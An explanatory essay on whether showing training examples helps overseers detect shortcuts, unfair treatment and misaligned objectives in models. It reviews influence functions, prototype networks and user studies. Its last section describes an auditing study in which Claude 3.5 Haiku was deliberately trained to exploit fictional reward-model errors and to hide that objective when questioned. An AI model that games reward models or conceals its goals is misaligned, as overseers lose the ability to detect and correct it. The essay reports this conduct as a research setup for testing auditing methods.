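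The method also helped the researchers discover a real fault. Lay annotators had marked the treatments in a collection of medical abstracts. Some included the dosage ("20 mg") and others left it out, which led the model to make mistakes on test abstracts that experts had labelled. For 97.9% of these mistakes, the training example that most supported the correct label and the one that most opposed it differed in whether the dosage was marked as part of the treatment. An overseer who saw the two side by side would have a good chance of spotting the inconsistency. With ordinary influence, the figure was 35.4%. Nearest neighbours reached 87.5%, but only when the researchers asked for the closest case with each label, a form of contrast example that requires already having some suspicion about the labels.

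Bacha and George extended training feature attribution to images. They first measure how far a training photograph z and a test photograph t pull the model's parameters in the same direction:

similarity(z, t) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(t) / ( |∇L(z)| × |∇L(t)| )

L is the loss, as in the influence formula. The result is close to 1 if a training step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on t, and negative if it raises the loss on t. The method then calculates how much this value would change if each pixel of the training photograph changed slightly, and shows these changes as a heatmap on the photograph. For the misclassified sheep, the heatmap marked the red square. Without the heatmap, an overseer would see a sheep in a field with a small square in the corner, and might not think the square important.

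They also checked that the marked pixels matter. They took training photographs that helped the model with a given test photograph, kept only the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest, and trained the model for one more step on these masked photographs. This lowered the loss on the test photograph by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised the loss by about the same amount.

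In another experiment, they varied the share of training photographs of dogs that had a coloured patch pasted on them from 0% to 100%, and then showed the model ships with the same patch. As more of the dogs carried the patch, the model mistook more of the ships for dogs, and a growing share of the strongest marks in the harmful training photographs fell on the patch. The marks therefore reflected how strongly the model relied on the shortcut. However, only someone who knew about the patch would test the model on ships that carried it.

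Neither Jain and colleagues nor Bacha and George tested their displays on overseers. Marking the important part would very likely help, because it removes much of the work that the nine students failed at. It is unknown how much it would help someone who has no suspicion and no wrong answers to start from.

### Since the blinded study

Nobody seems to have repeated the blinded design with image or text classifiers in 2025 or 2026, although in auditing games with language models, the people looking for the fault are also not told what it is. Despite its title, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares methods for correcting shortcuts and does not test whether people can find them. The ratings from Adebayo and colleagues' 200 participants are therefore still the most direct evidence on whether influential examples help people find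 shortcuts they don't already suspect in classifiers.

The closest later study is *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025). Six graduate students in computer science inspected prototype networks trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds or cats from dogs. In the training data, the background was a shortcut for both tasks. For each prototype, the students saw the ten image patches that matched it best and marked the prototype if it did not focus on the animal. Two students checked each network, and they agreed on 97.9% of the bird prototypes and 82.4% of the cat and dog prototypes.

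High agreement does not prove that the students were right, and two people can agree on most prototypes by leaving most of them unmarked. But the students' judgements helped improve the bird network. After the researchers removed the marked prototypes and retrained the network with a method that used the students' feedback, its accuracy on the group of photographs it handled worst rose from 71.9% to 79.4%. With ordinary retraining after the same removals, it reached only 72.5%.

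The instructions told these students what shortcuts are, gave the example of wolves and snow, and told them to mark anything that was not the animal. The students also did not have to choose test cases, because the display showed every prototype the network used, whether or not a particular photograph matched it. The study supports the first half of the conditional view, that people who know what to look for can recognise a visible shortcut from examples. It also suggests that the warning can be quite general, since the students did not need to be told about water or bamboo.

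Other recent research uses software to suggest possible shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests a program that looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of a classifier's decisions and describes them in words. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in the training data, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The program clearly described three of the four and raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. For the fourth, which was wind, it reported only "a continuous sound". An overseer given that description would still have to listen to some recordings to identify the sound, but would know what to listen for.

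## Whether the examples shown are the ones the model relied on

In most of the experiments so far, people had trouble seeing what the examples had in common. An overseer who does see it can still reach the wrong conclusion, because the examples may not reflect how the model works. Suppose the software that chooses the examples compares photographs only by colour. For a new photograph of a wolf on snow, it would show five other snowy photographs even if the model relied only on the animal, and an overseer alert to shortcuts might reject a sound model.

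*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful.

### Choosing a layer and a distance

The nearest neighbours of a photograph depend on which of the model's layers the software reads and how it measures distance. The new husky is at (0.90, 0.48), where the first number rises with snow and the second responds to the muzzle. A photograph at (0.45, 0.24) is 0.51 away in a straight line, and many others are closer. But it is a perfect match by cosine similarity, which compares only the proportions between the numbers. The dot product, which multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results, tends to be higher for photographs with large numbers. It is 1.85 for a photograph at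 (2.00, 0.10), compared with 1.04 for the wolf at (0.88, 0.52), which is much closer to the husky in a straight line. An overseer could therefore see three different sets of photographs for the same prediction, depending on the measure.

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 ways of picking examples on images, text and tables. To test faithfulness, they ranked the training cases twice, once with the trained model and once with a copy whose parameters were random. If the two rankings are similar, the examples have little to do with what the model learned. They also ran two tests of plausibility. The same-class test checks whether the top-ranked case has the label that the model predicted for the test case. For the subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a model on the merged classes, and checked whether the top-ranked case came from the same original class as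 the test case.

| How the software picks cases | Depends on the trained model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, raw input | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Straight-line distance, all hidden layers | No | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | No | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
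| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Distance on the raw input fails the first test because it ignores the model. Distance across all the layers also failed, since the two rankings had a correlation above 0.7 on some datasets. This is presumably because the early layers preserve much of the input even in an untrained network. An overseer who studied such neighbours could learn mostly about the photographs. The last hidden layer is a safer choice, but a method could pass the test without showing any difference between a snow detector and a sound model, because both differ from an untrained network.

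Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the measure that Bacha and George later used for their sheep. Its near-perfect score on the same-class test is largely a matter of arithmetic. For a logistic regression model, the measure splits into two factors:

similarity(z, t) = cos(error on z, error on t) × cos(input z, input t)

The error is the list of predicted probabilities minus the list for the label in question. If the model gives a photograph labelled "wolf" a 90% probability of being a wolf, the error is (−0.1, 0.1). For a photograph labelled "husky", the signs are reversed. With two classes, the first factor is therefore exactly 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. As long as the inputs are at all alike, the top-ranked case will have the predicted label, whatever the model relied on.

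The plausibility tests can also penalise examples that would help an overseer. Hanawa and colleagues describe a model that classifies a cat as an animal, and call it nonsensical to explain that classification with a picture of a frog. But if the model had recognised both animals by a green background, the frog would be the most useful picture to show.

Influence functions did badly on these tests because the same few training cases kept ranking highest. Their scores depend on the size of a training case's gradient as well as its direction. For example, a case with a gradient of size 50 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 2.5, while a better match with a size of 2 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8. Cosine similarity leaves out size, which makes the examples look more sensible. However, a training case with a large gradient may have affected many predictions, so leaving out size could make the examples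 less faithful.

Even a well-chosen distance does not measure how much an example contributed to the model. If the developer added a photograph to the collection after training, the software could rank it as the nearest neighbour, although it had no effect on the model. Removing the five nearest wolves and retraining would probably change nothing, because the model would learn the same rule from hundreds of other wolves on snow. Nearest neighbours show which cases the model represents similarly, which is useful for finding a shortcut. But distance usually counts every number in the list equally, while the model gives some of them much more weight when it computes the label. The weighted neighbours in Kenny and colleagues' digit experiments allowed for this.

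### Prototype matches that people cannot interpret

Prototype networks compute their predictions from the similarities they display, so the examples shown do contribute to the prediction. But those similarities may not match what a person would consider similar. In the HIVE study, people's ratings of the matches were almost unrelated to ProtoTree's scores. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a network's similarity scores can differ completely from human judgments.

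In their first experiment, they altered photographs of birds too slightly for people to notice. Before the alteration, a ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterwards, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score, and still named the correct species. The researchers tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs and could move the match of at least one of the top five prototypes in 99.5% of them for one network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to resist such changes cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Since someone has to design the alteration, the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary matches are wrong.

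Their second experiment is more worrying for oversight because the problem it shows could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species and left the rest alone, as might happen if a developer collected pictures from two sources. People can hardly see the compression. The networks correctly classified 80% to 82% of test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% of the uncompressed originals. If each species had about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the 100 affected species fell by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

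The networks had clearly learned to use the compression, but the display still compared one part of a bird with a similar-looking part of another. An overseer would see a reasonable match, and would not see the compression even if they strongly suspected a shortcut. Compressing randomly chosen training photographs, regardless of species, largely solved the problem, with accuracy of 75% to 78% on both kinds of test photograph. But a developer would need to know about the compression to try this.

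### A yellow square on the stop signs

The display may also omit a shortcut that people can easily see. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, pasted a yellow square onto every stop sign in a set of training photographs and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for stop signs. It recognised all the test signs with a square but only 6.5% of those without one.

ProtoPNet's own maps did not clearly mark the square for any of the ten prototypes, though two seemed to cover part of it. The other eight must also have carried information about the square. When the researchers removed the two, accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6%, but it rose again to 88.8% after they retrained the last layer, which sets the weights of the remaining prototypes. Accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%.

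The maps are coarse because the software stretches a small grid over the whole photograph. With a 7-by-7 grid and a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 pixels, and the network computes the numbers in a cell from a much larger area. Gautam and colleagues therefore developed a method that starts from a prototype's similarity score and works backwards through the network to the pixels. At most layers, it divides the score among the units that contributed to it:

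share of unit i = (contribution of i to unit j / total input to j) × score of j

They tested it on a second network, for which only half of the training signs had the square. ProtoPNet's maps suggested that two prototypes had learned the square, but removing them left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. The finer maps marked the square for all ten prototypes, strongly for seven and weakly for three. To check the maps, the researchers copied the highest-ranked pixels into a random image, a few at a time. The image's similarity to the prototypes rose faster with pixels from the finer maps. The method also worked on a shortcut nobody had planted. For a prototype of a horse, ProtoPNet's map covered a corner with grass and a photographer's watermark, while the finer map marked the watermark's text.

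Marking the right pixels should help an overseer, although Gautam and colleagues did not test this on anyone who was unaware of the square. It would not help with the compressed bird photographs, since compression affects the whole image. The failure of their repair also suggests that overseers who delete the suspicious prototypes and approve the rest may still be approving a faulty model. Enouen and Galhotra's bird network likewise improved very little when they removed the marked prototypes and retrained it in the ordinary way.

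### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a training case were removed, which researchers can check by removing the case and retraining. The estimates usually match the result well for logistic regression. They are less reliable for deep networks, whose loss is not convex and whose Hessian may not be invertible.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a network with 25.5 million parameters, it would have about 650 trillion entries. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual way around both problems. The software replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix and adds a small constant to its diagonal (called damping) so that an inverse exists. It then approximates the inverse, either by making thousands of small corrections based on random batches of data or by splitting each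 layer's part of the matrix into two much smaller matrices.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the effects of retraining without each case. On a small dataset of flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 for one trained without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, using the test case with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for a much deeper one. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both photographs they tried.

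These figures may make influence functions look worse than they are. For the digits and ImageNet, Basu and colleagues compared only the 40 or 50 training cases with the highest scores, so a low correlation means the order near the top is unreliable, but these cases may still matter more than others. Retraining was also a noisy standard. When they trained the ImageNet model a little longer without removing anything, the loss on one of the two photographs fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one training photograph out of 1.2 million.

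Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining. They traced most of the disagreement with retraining to three differences. The formula starts from the finished model instead of from random parameters. It also includes damping, which keeps the parameters close to where they were. Finally, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining mixes the effect of removing a case with the effect of training for longer. In most networks, errors in the calculation itself were at least ten times smaller.

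According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions approximate the parameters θ that minimise

D(θ, θₛ) − L(z, θ)/n + (λ/2)·|θ − θₛ|²

Here θₛ is the parameters of the finished model, D measures how far its predictions on the training data have changed, and λ is the damping constant. The scores estimate what would happen if the model had to fit one training case slightly worse while its predictions and parameters changed as little as possible.

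Later researchers have largely accepted this account. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to apply the scores to large language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as exact for this other quantity. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still concludes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

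The reply helps an overseer who wants to know which training cases are tied to the model's current behaviour, or which ones have wrong labels. Many people would take a list of "influential examples" to mean that the model would have answered differently without the cases shown, and the reply does not justify telling an overseer that.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

Retraining has a further complication, because a model trained twice on the same data can come out differently if its starting parameters or the order of the cases change. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the average error of a prediction about retraining into two parts:

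average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcomes between runs

No method can reduce the variance by studying the data, so Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting parameters and the order of the cases fixed, and ask how one particular model would have turned out if trained on different data. This suits an overseer who has to approve a single model.

They evaluate their method with the linear datamodeling score, which researchers calculate for a test case t as follows:

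1. Remove a random set of training cases, such as 1% of the data, retrain the model, and record its loss on t. Repeat this with many different sets.
2. For each set, predict the change in the loss by adding up the influence scores of the removed cases and multiplying the sum by −1/n.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted losses and the actual ones.

A score of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and a score near 0 means it did no better than chance. If the predicted changes for three sets are 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, and the actual changes are 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01, the score is 1, even though every prediction was too low.

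On a small image classifier, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25. On a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC goes back through the whole training run and calculates, step by step, how extra weight on each training case would have changed the final loss, without needing the Hessian. This requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so developers may have to adjust theirs.

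The main drawback is that each test case takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining all 400 of the developer's new pictures of wolves and huskies would take as much as 1,200 to 2,000 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by analysing combinations of test cases together. For 500 test cases and 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.91 on images and 0.995 on a small language model. The best of the methods that need less computation scored 0.34 and 0.39 with about a tenth of MAGIC's computation, and 0.45 and 0.55 with a fifth. Accurate scores are therefore practical for a few important cases, but not yet for routine use on every output.

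Examples can also look convincing when they don't affect the model as predicted. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to look for training examples that affected whether four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. One high-scoring example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that she was a fictional character. An overseer would probably accept this as a source of the behaviour. But when the researchers deleted the highest-scoring examples or doubled their weight, the effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted.

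Rewriting the responses in the selected examples changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting random ones, so the scores contained relevant information. The predictions still failed, possibly because Luo and colleagues used one of the approximations that MAGIC replaces, or because they changed 2.5% of the data at once, whereas the formula describes very small changes.

### How much better estimates would help

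If the examples shown contained the model's fault 60% of the time, and an overseer who saw such examples recognised the fault 10% of the time, the overseer would find it in 6% of cases. Perfect estimates of which examples the model relied on would raise this to only 10%, even if they always brought up the fault, while better recognition could raise it to as much as 60%.

These numbers are invented, but the user studies suggest that recognizing the problem in the examples is often harder than finding examples that show it. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the influential images tended to carry the planted signal, but people who saw them still gave faulty and sound models similar ratings.

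Better estimates should help most when a few unusual cases cause the fault, as the four children did in Koh and Liang's hospital data. In the husky collection, by contrast, 490 photographs of wolves on snow all support the same shortcut. If they contribute about equally, the five on the screen account for only about 1% of that support. Even an exact ranking would choose those five by tiny differences, and the overseer would still have to work out that the snow mattered.

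## Whether similar cases help people notice unfair treatment

Unfair treatment is harder to show than reliance on snow, which is at least visible in the photographs, because it is a difference in how a model treats two groups, and a case and its nearest neighbours may all come from the same group. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) adopts the definition that a model discriminates if it decides differently about two people who are alike in every relevant way and differ only in a characteristic such as race. An overseer therefore has to compare at least one such pair of cases.

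It is also harder to tell whether an overseer has succeeded. Most studies ask people how fair a decision seems, and people may call a decision unfair because the explanation gives them little information, whether or not the model is biased.

### A refusal and its matched pair

Suppose a lender trains a model on its staff's past decisions, and the staff were stricter with group B than with group A. The model gives each applicant points for their finances, deducts 8 points from anyone in group B, and approves a loan at 60 points or more. Ines, who is in group B, has 64 points for her finances but 56 after the deduction, so the model rejects her. The software then ranks past applicants by how similar they are to her, counting both the finances and the deduction.

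| Applicant | Group | Points for finances | Final score | Decision | Distance from Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | B | 64 | 56 | Refused | |
| First neighbour | B | 64 | 56 | Refused | 0 |
| Second neighbour | B | 63 | 55 | Refused | 1 |
| Third neighbour | B | 66 | 58 | Refused | 2 |
| Nearest approved applicant | B | 68 | 60 | Approved | 4 |
| Matched applicant | A | 64 | 64 | Approved | 8 |

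An overseer who looks at the three neighbours sees that the lender refused three other people with much the same finances, which looks like consistent treatment. The applicant who would expose the problem has exactly Ines's finances but is 8 points away because of the deduction. A larger deduction would push this applicant further down the list, so the more heavily a model penalises group B, the less likely the overseer is to see anyone from group A. A contrast example would not help either, because the nearest approved applicant is also in group B and has slightly better finances. Ines would therefore seem to have narrowly missed the threshold.

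The overseer needs a matched pair, which is two cases that differ only in the applicant's group. The software can find one by searching the records, or create one by changing the group in Ines's application and running the model again. Either way, the applicant in group A gets the loan and Ines does not, and their finances cannot be the reason because they are the same.

Matched pairs can miss unfairness too. The deduction changes the decision only for people in group B with 60 to 67 points for their finances, so a pair with 80 points each would get the same decision. And if the model deducted points for Ines's postcode instead of her group, changing only her group would have no effect, even if nearly everyone with that postcode was in group B.

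### Similar people as a reason for a decision

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how people react to decisions explained by a similar case. They invented scenarios in which a computer had decided against someone, for instance by refusing a loan or freezing a bank account. The case-based explanation described one similar person from the past. In one scenario, Sarah did not qualify for the cheapest car insurance, and the explanation described Claire, a customer with a similar driving record who had an accident the following year. The other explanations gave the weight of each factor, the changes that would have reversed the decision, or statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

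In one online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases, seeing either the same kind of explanation every time or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. But in another experiment, 65 people saw the same person refused four times, with a different kind of explanation each time, and they rated the process as less fair when the explanation showed a similar case than when it listed what would have reversed the decision.

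Interviews with 19 other people suggest why. One participant complained, "I don't know how many previous customers they're basing it on". Another pointed out that one employee's poor performance does not mean a similar employee will also do badly. These are sensible objections to judging anyone by a single similar case, but they apply equally to a fair model. Binns and colleagues did not use a model to make the decisions, so there was no model bias to find. The lower ratings are more like the indiscriminate suspicion of Ben, the hypothetical overseer, than the detection of bias.

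Dodge and colleagues used the same four kinds of explanation with a real model and a known bias. They trained a logistic regression model on records of criminal defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. One version learned from the raw data, and the other from data that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. In the raw version, the coefficient for race was 0.177 to the disadvantage of African American defendants, which multiplies the odds of a "will reoffend" prediction by

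e^0.177 ≈ 1.19

This raises a probability of 50% to about 54%. The bias slightly shifts every African American defendant's score, but changing the defendant's race reversed the prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, all with predicted probabilities close to 50%.

The researchers recruited 160 online workers, each of whom saw one version of the model and one kind of explanation. Each worker judged six defendants, including two for whom changing their race would have reversed the raw model's prediction. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "How the software made the prediction was fair" from 1 to 7.

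Across all the explanations, workers rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others, and the raw model as less fair than the processed one. Case-based explanations widened the gap between race-dependent and other predictions more than feature weights did, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Workers also rated decisions as somewhat less fair overall with case-based explanations than with feature weights (p = 0.06) or demographic statistics (p = 0.08). Case-based explanations therefore seem to have lowered ratings for all decisions relative to these other explanations, and a little more for the biased ones.

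The extra drop for biased decisions does not mean that workers had noticed the role of race. Where possible, the case-based explanation gave the share of defendants with identical features whose outcome matched the prediction. Race was one of those features, so the identical defendants were all of the same race, like Ines's neighbours. Because the race-dependent predictions were borderline, workers often saw a share close to half. One worker objected that a defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. That is a good reason to doubt a prediction, whether or not the model used race.

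Workers reacted to race much more clearly when the explanation stated that a defendant of another race would have received the opposite prediction. This statement describes a matched pair, two defendants who differ only in race. It lowered the fairness ratings from workers who thought using race was unfair, but not from the third of workers who thought it was fair or were neutral. Those workers could understand that the prediction depended on race and still rate it as fair.

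### Describing the training data as a whole

A few similar cases also cannot show whether a group is underrepresented in the training data. Ines's three neighbours might come from 500 group B applicants or from only 12. A summary of the data would show which. If it also gave approval rates, say 60% for group A and 30% for group B, the overseer would have a reason to look for matched pairs.

*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) tested summaries of this kind on 27 people, nine of whom had experience with machine learning. The summaries covered how developers had collected the data, who was in it, and what problems it had. Each participant saw four fictional systems. Two had fairly balanced data, and two had obvious warning signs, such as small samples and uneven numbers of men and women. The median fairness rating, on a scale from 4 to 28, was 22.5 for the systems with balanced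 data and 17.5 for those with warning signs. Eighteen participants considered the demographic information the most influential part, and 12 said it helped them see possible biases.

Participants evidently took the summaries into account, but the experiment was an easy test of whether they could spot bias. Some summaries stated outright that the data had known problems. The warning signs also appeared only with two systems, one for bail decisions and one for recognising facial expressions, which people may distrust more than speech recognition whatever the data. Six participants said the summaries were not enough to judge fairness, and three of them, all with machine learning experience, wanted to know how the system reached its decisions.

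They had a point, because the make-up of the data does not determine how a model treats people. A dataset can have equal numbers from each group and still have biased labels. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* tested an extreme link between group and label. According to Penn State, the researchers showed people training data for an emotion-recognition system in which all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black. If there were equal numbers of each, a summary that listed only race would make this dataset look balanced. The pattern was visible in the faces, but most participants did not notice it.

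*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether people can see a group bias in training examples. It reports that participants judged the system by whether it performed worse for one race rather than by the pattern in the examples, which counts against the view that people readily see what a set of cases has in common. However, Black participants perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black, so people may notice such a pattern more easily when it reflects badly on their own group.

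In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), Anik and Bunt asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a continuous story or as a set of questions and answers. The format affected what people emphasised, how accurate their criticisms were, and how useful they found the explanation. In *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, a summary on his website, Anik adds that people who read the story connected several problems, while those who read the questions and answers made more specific criticisms but looked into only what they already suspected. He gives no figures, but this fits the conditional view, because someone who does not suspect that the hiring data contain few women may never open the answer that would reveal it.

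Written criticisms measure detection more directly than fairness ratings do, because researchers can check them against the data, but they are still hard to score. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) note that participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information, and that someone can list plausible weaknesses without understanding the system well.

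### When fairness ratings change without any detection

A direct test would compare how well overseers tell biased models from unbiased ones with similar cases and with matched pairs. Nobody seems to have run one in 2025 or 2026. Recent studies give more reasons not to treat people's fairness ratings as evidence that they have detected a bias or ruled one out.

One reason is that presentation alone can raise the rating. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), Anik and Bunt gave 32 people either short or detailed accounts of training data with the same core content. People who read the detailed accounts rated the systems as fairer and more trustworthy and felt they understood them better, though they found the accounts more demanding. If the added detail did not help them judge the systems, the extra trust was unwarranted. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*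 (2024) found a similar effect in an experiment with 597 people. Participants expected more fairness and had more trust when cues indicated that the training data or the people who labelled them were racially diverse.

People's judgments of fairness can also differ from standard measures of bias. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. When models trained on each race separately were equally accurate, participants preferred a joint system that was equally accurate for both. When the separate models differed, for example with 88% accuracy for one race and 78% for the other, participants tended to think it fairer for the joint system to keep that difference. An overseer with this view could notice a gap between groups and still approve the system, so a low bias rating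 would not mean that the overseer had missed the gap.

Researchers can avoid the problem with ratings by measuring people's decisions, but this has its own difficulties. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations from a simulated AI, and 32 with recommendations and a chart that showed how biased the AI supposedly was. The researchers calculated how much each person's accuracy differed between African American and white candidates, ignoring the direction of the difference. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points for people deciding alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. The researchers conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer.

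However, a gap measured in this way shrinks as people make more decisions, even if they have no bias at all. For someone who is right with probability p for both races and judges n candidates of each, the expected gap is about

0.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

Participants were right about 60% of the time and judged 4, 8 and 16 candidates of each race in the three conditions. Chance alone would therefore produce average gaps of about 28, 20 and 14 points, close to the pattern the researchers found. They had run a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter. Judging by these figures, however, most or all of the apparent improvement could come from the longer tasks.

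## Whether training examples help auditors find misaligned objectives

A misaligned objective can be even harder to see in individual outputs than unfair treatment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compare a model with such an objective to a corporate spy who does good work while secretly seeking power. They say a language model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including ones not seen in training. Auditors, who look for misaligned objectives, therefore have to find one reason behind many different answers.

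Training data can help auditors find a misaligned objective only if software can identify the data that taught it, auditors can understand what those data teach, and they can then judge the model correctly. Researchers have tested how well software identifies the data much more thoroughly than how well people use them.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Chatbot developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate people's ratings of answers. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot from Anthropic, an objective of this kind:

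1. They trained it on AI-written documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. The errors were fictional, and the documents credited an invented Oxford study with finding them. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it does not belong, and penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor.
2. They used example answers and rewards to train the chatbot to exploit 47 of these errors.
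3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when someone questioned it.

The researchers used the other five errors as a test and filtered them out of the example answers. The model still came to exploit them much more often. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, the model exploited the five about as often as before (20% of the time, compared with 17%). The model trained with the documents also exploited new errors that it had just read about in a news article. It had therefore learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

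Four teams then investigated the model in an auditing game without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them received training data, including 4.5 million text sequences, of which only 1 in 10,000 came from the documents about reward models. Someone who read 1,000 sequences at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing one from those documents. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the 52 behaviours and explain why the model often ended its poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five test errors.

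| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and data | Interrogation and internal features | 31 |
| 3 | Model and data, but no feature tools | Interrogation, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

All three teams with access to the training data succeeded. The fourth identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Marks and colleagues think it struggled partly because it could not rule out that the developers had trained the model directly to show each odd behaviour. With the training data, the team could often have ruled this out by checking that there were no demonstrations of the behaviour. Showing auditors similar training examples is a poor way to establish that demonstrations are absent.

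Four teams are too few to show how much the data helped, especially since the teams differed in size and background. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and had no access to the model's internal workings. Its closest comparison is the third team, which in practice only talked to the model and searched the data, but that comparison has only one team on each side.

The game was also unrealistically easy for the teams with data, because the documents explicitly stated the cause of the behaviour. In practice, a model might learn an objective from thousands of texts that never mention it. The documents were also grouped together in the data, so anyone who found one could quickly find several more.

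### Searching with a description or a demonstration

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested whether the teams could have found the revealing documents by searching the data. Keyword searches worked if the auditor happened to choose the right keywords. Half of the texts containing "AI model" were revealing documents, compared with fewer than 1 in 400 of those containing both "movie" and "recommend".

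They also tried semantic search, which finds texts similar in meaning to a query. A small language model turns the query and each training text into a list of numbers, and the software ranks the texts by their cosine similarity to the query. The table shows how far down the ranking the first revealing document appeared.

| Query | Position of the first revealing document |
|---|---|
| "AI model" | 6 |
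| A sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours | 20 |
| A description of always writing numbers with decimal places | 1 |
| A description of recommending popular movies | 32 |
| A description of the self-referential poems | Not found |
| An actual answer that shows one of the behaviours | Usually not found |

A description of a suspicious behaviour often led auditors to the training documents behind it, but a demonstration usually did not. The model had learned that reward models favour chocolate from documents that read like research papers, company memos and blog posts about AI. A demonstration of the behaviour, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, does not resemble those documents.

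This is a serious problem for nearest-neighbour explanations, which start from such a demonstration. For the omelette, the closest training cases would probably be other recipes with unnecessary chocolate, since the researchers had trained the model on such answers. An auditor could reasonably and correctly conclude that the model had picked up a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, but this would not explain the poems. For a poem with the extra verse, the neighbours would probably be ordinary poems, because the example answers contained few or no such verses.

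The semantic search used a separate language model, whereas nearest neighbours normally come from the audited model's own internal representation. The recipe might be closer to the documents in that representation. Marks and colleagues did not test such nearest neighbours, but they found a part of the representation that links the two.

### Getting from the behaviour to the data through internal features

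Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal representation into simpler parts called features. If h is the list of numbers that represents a word in its context, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + a₃·v₃ + … + b

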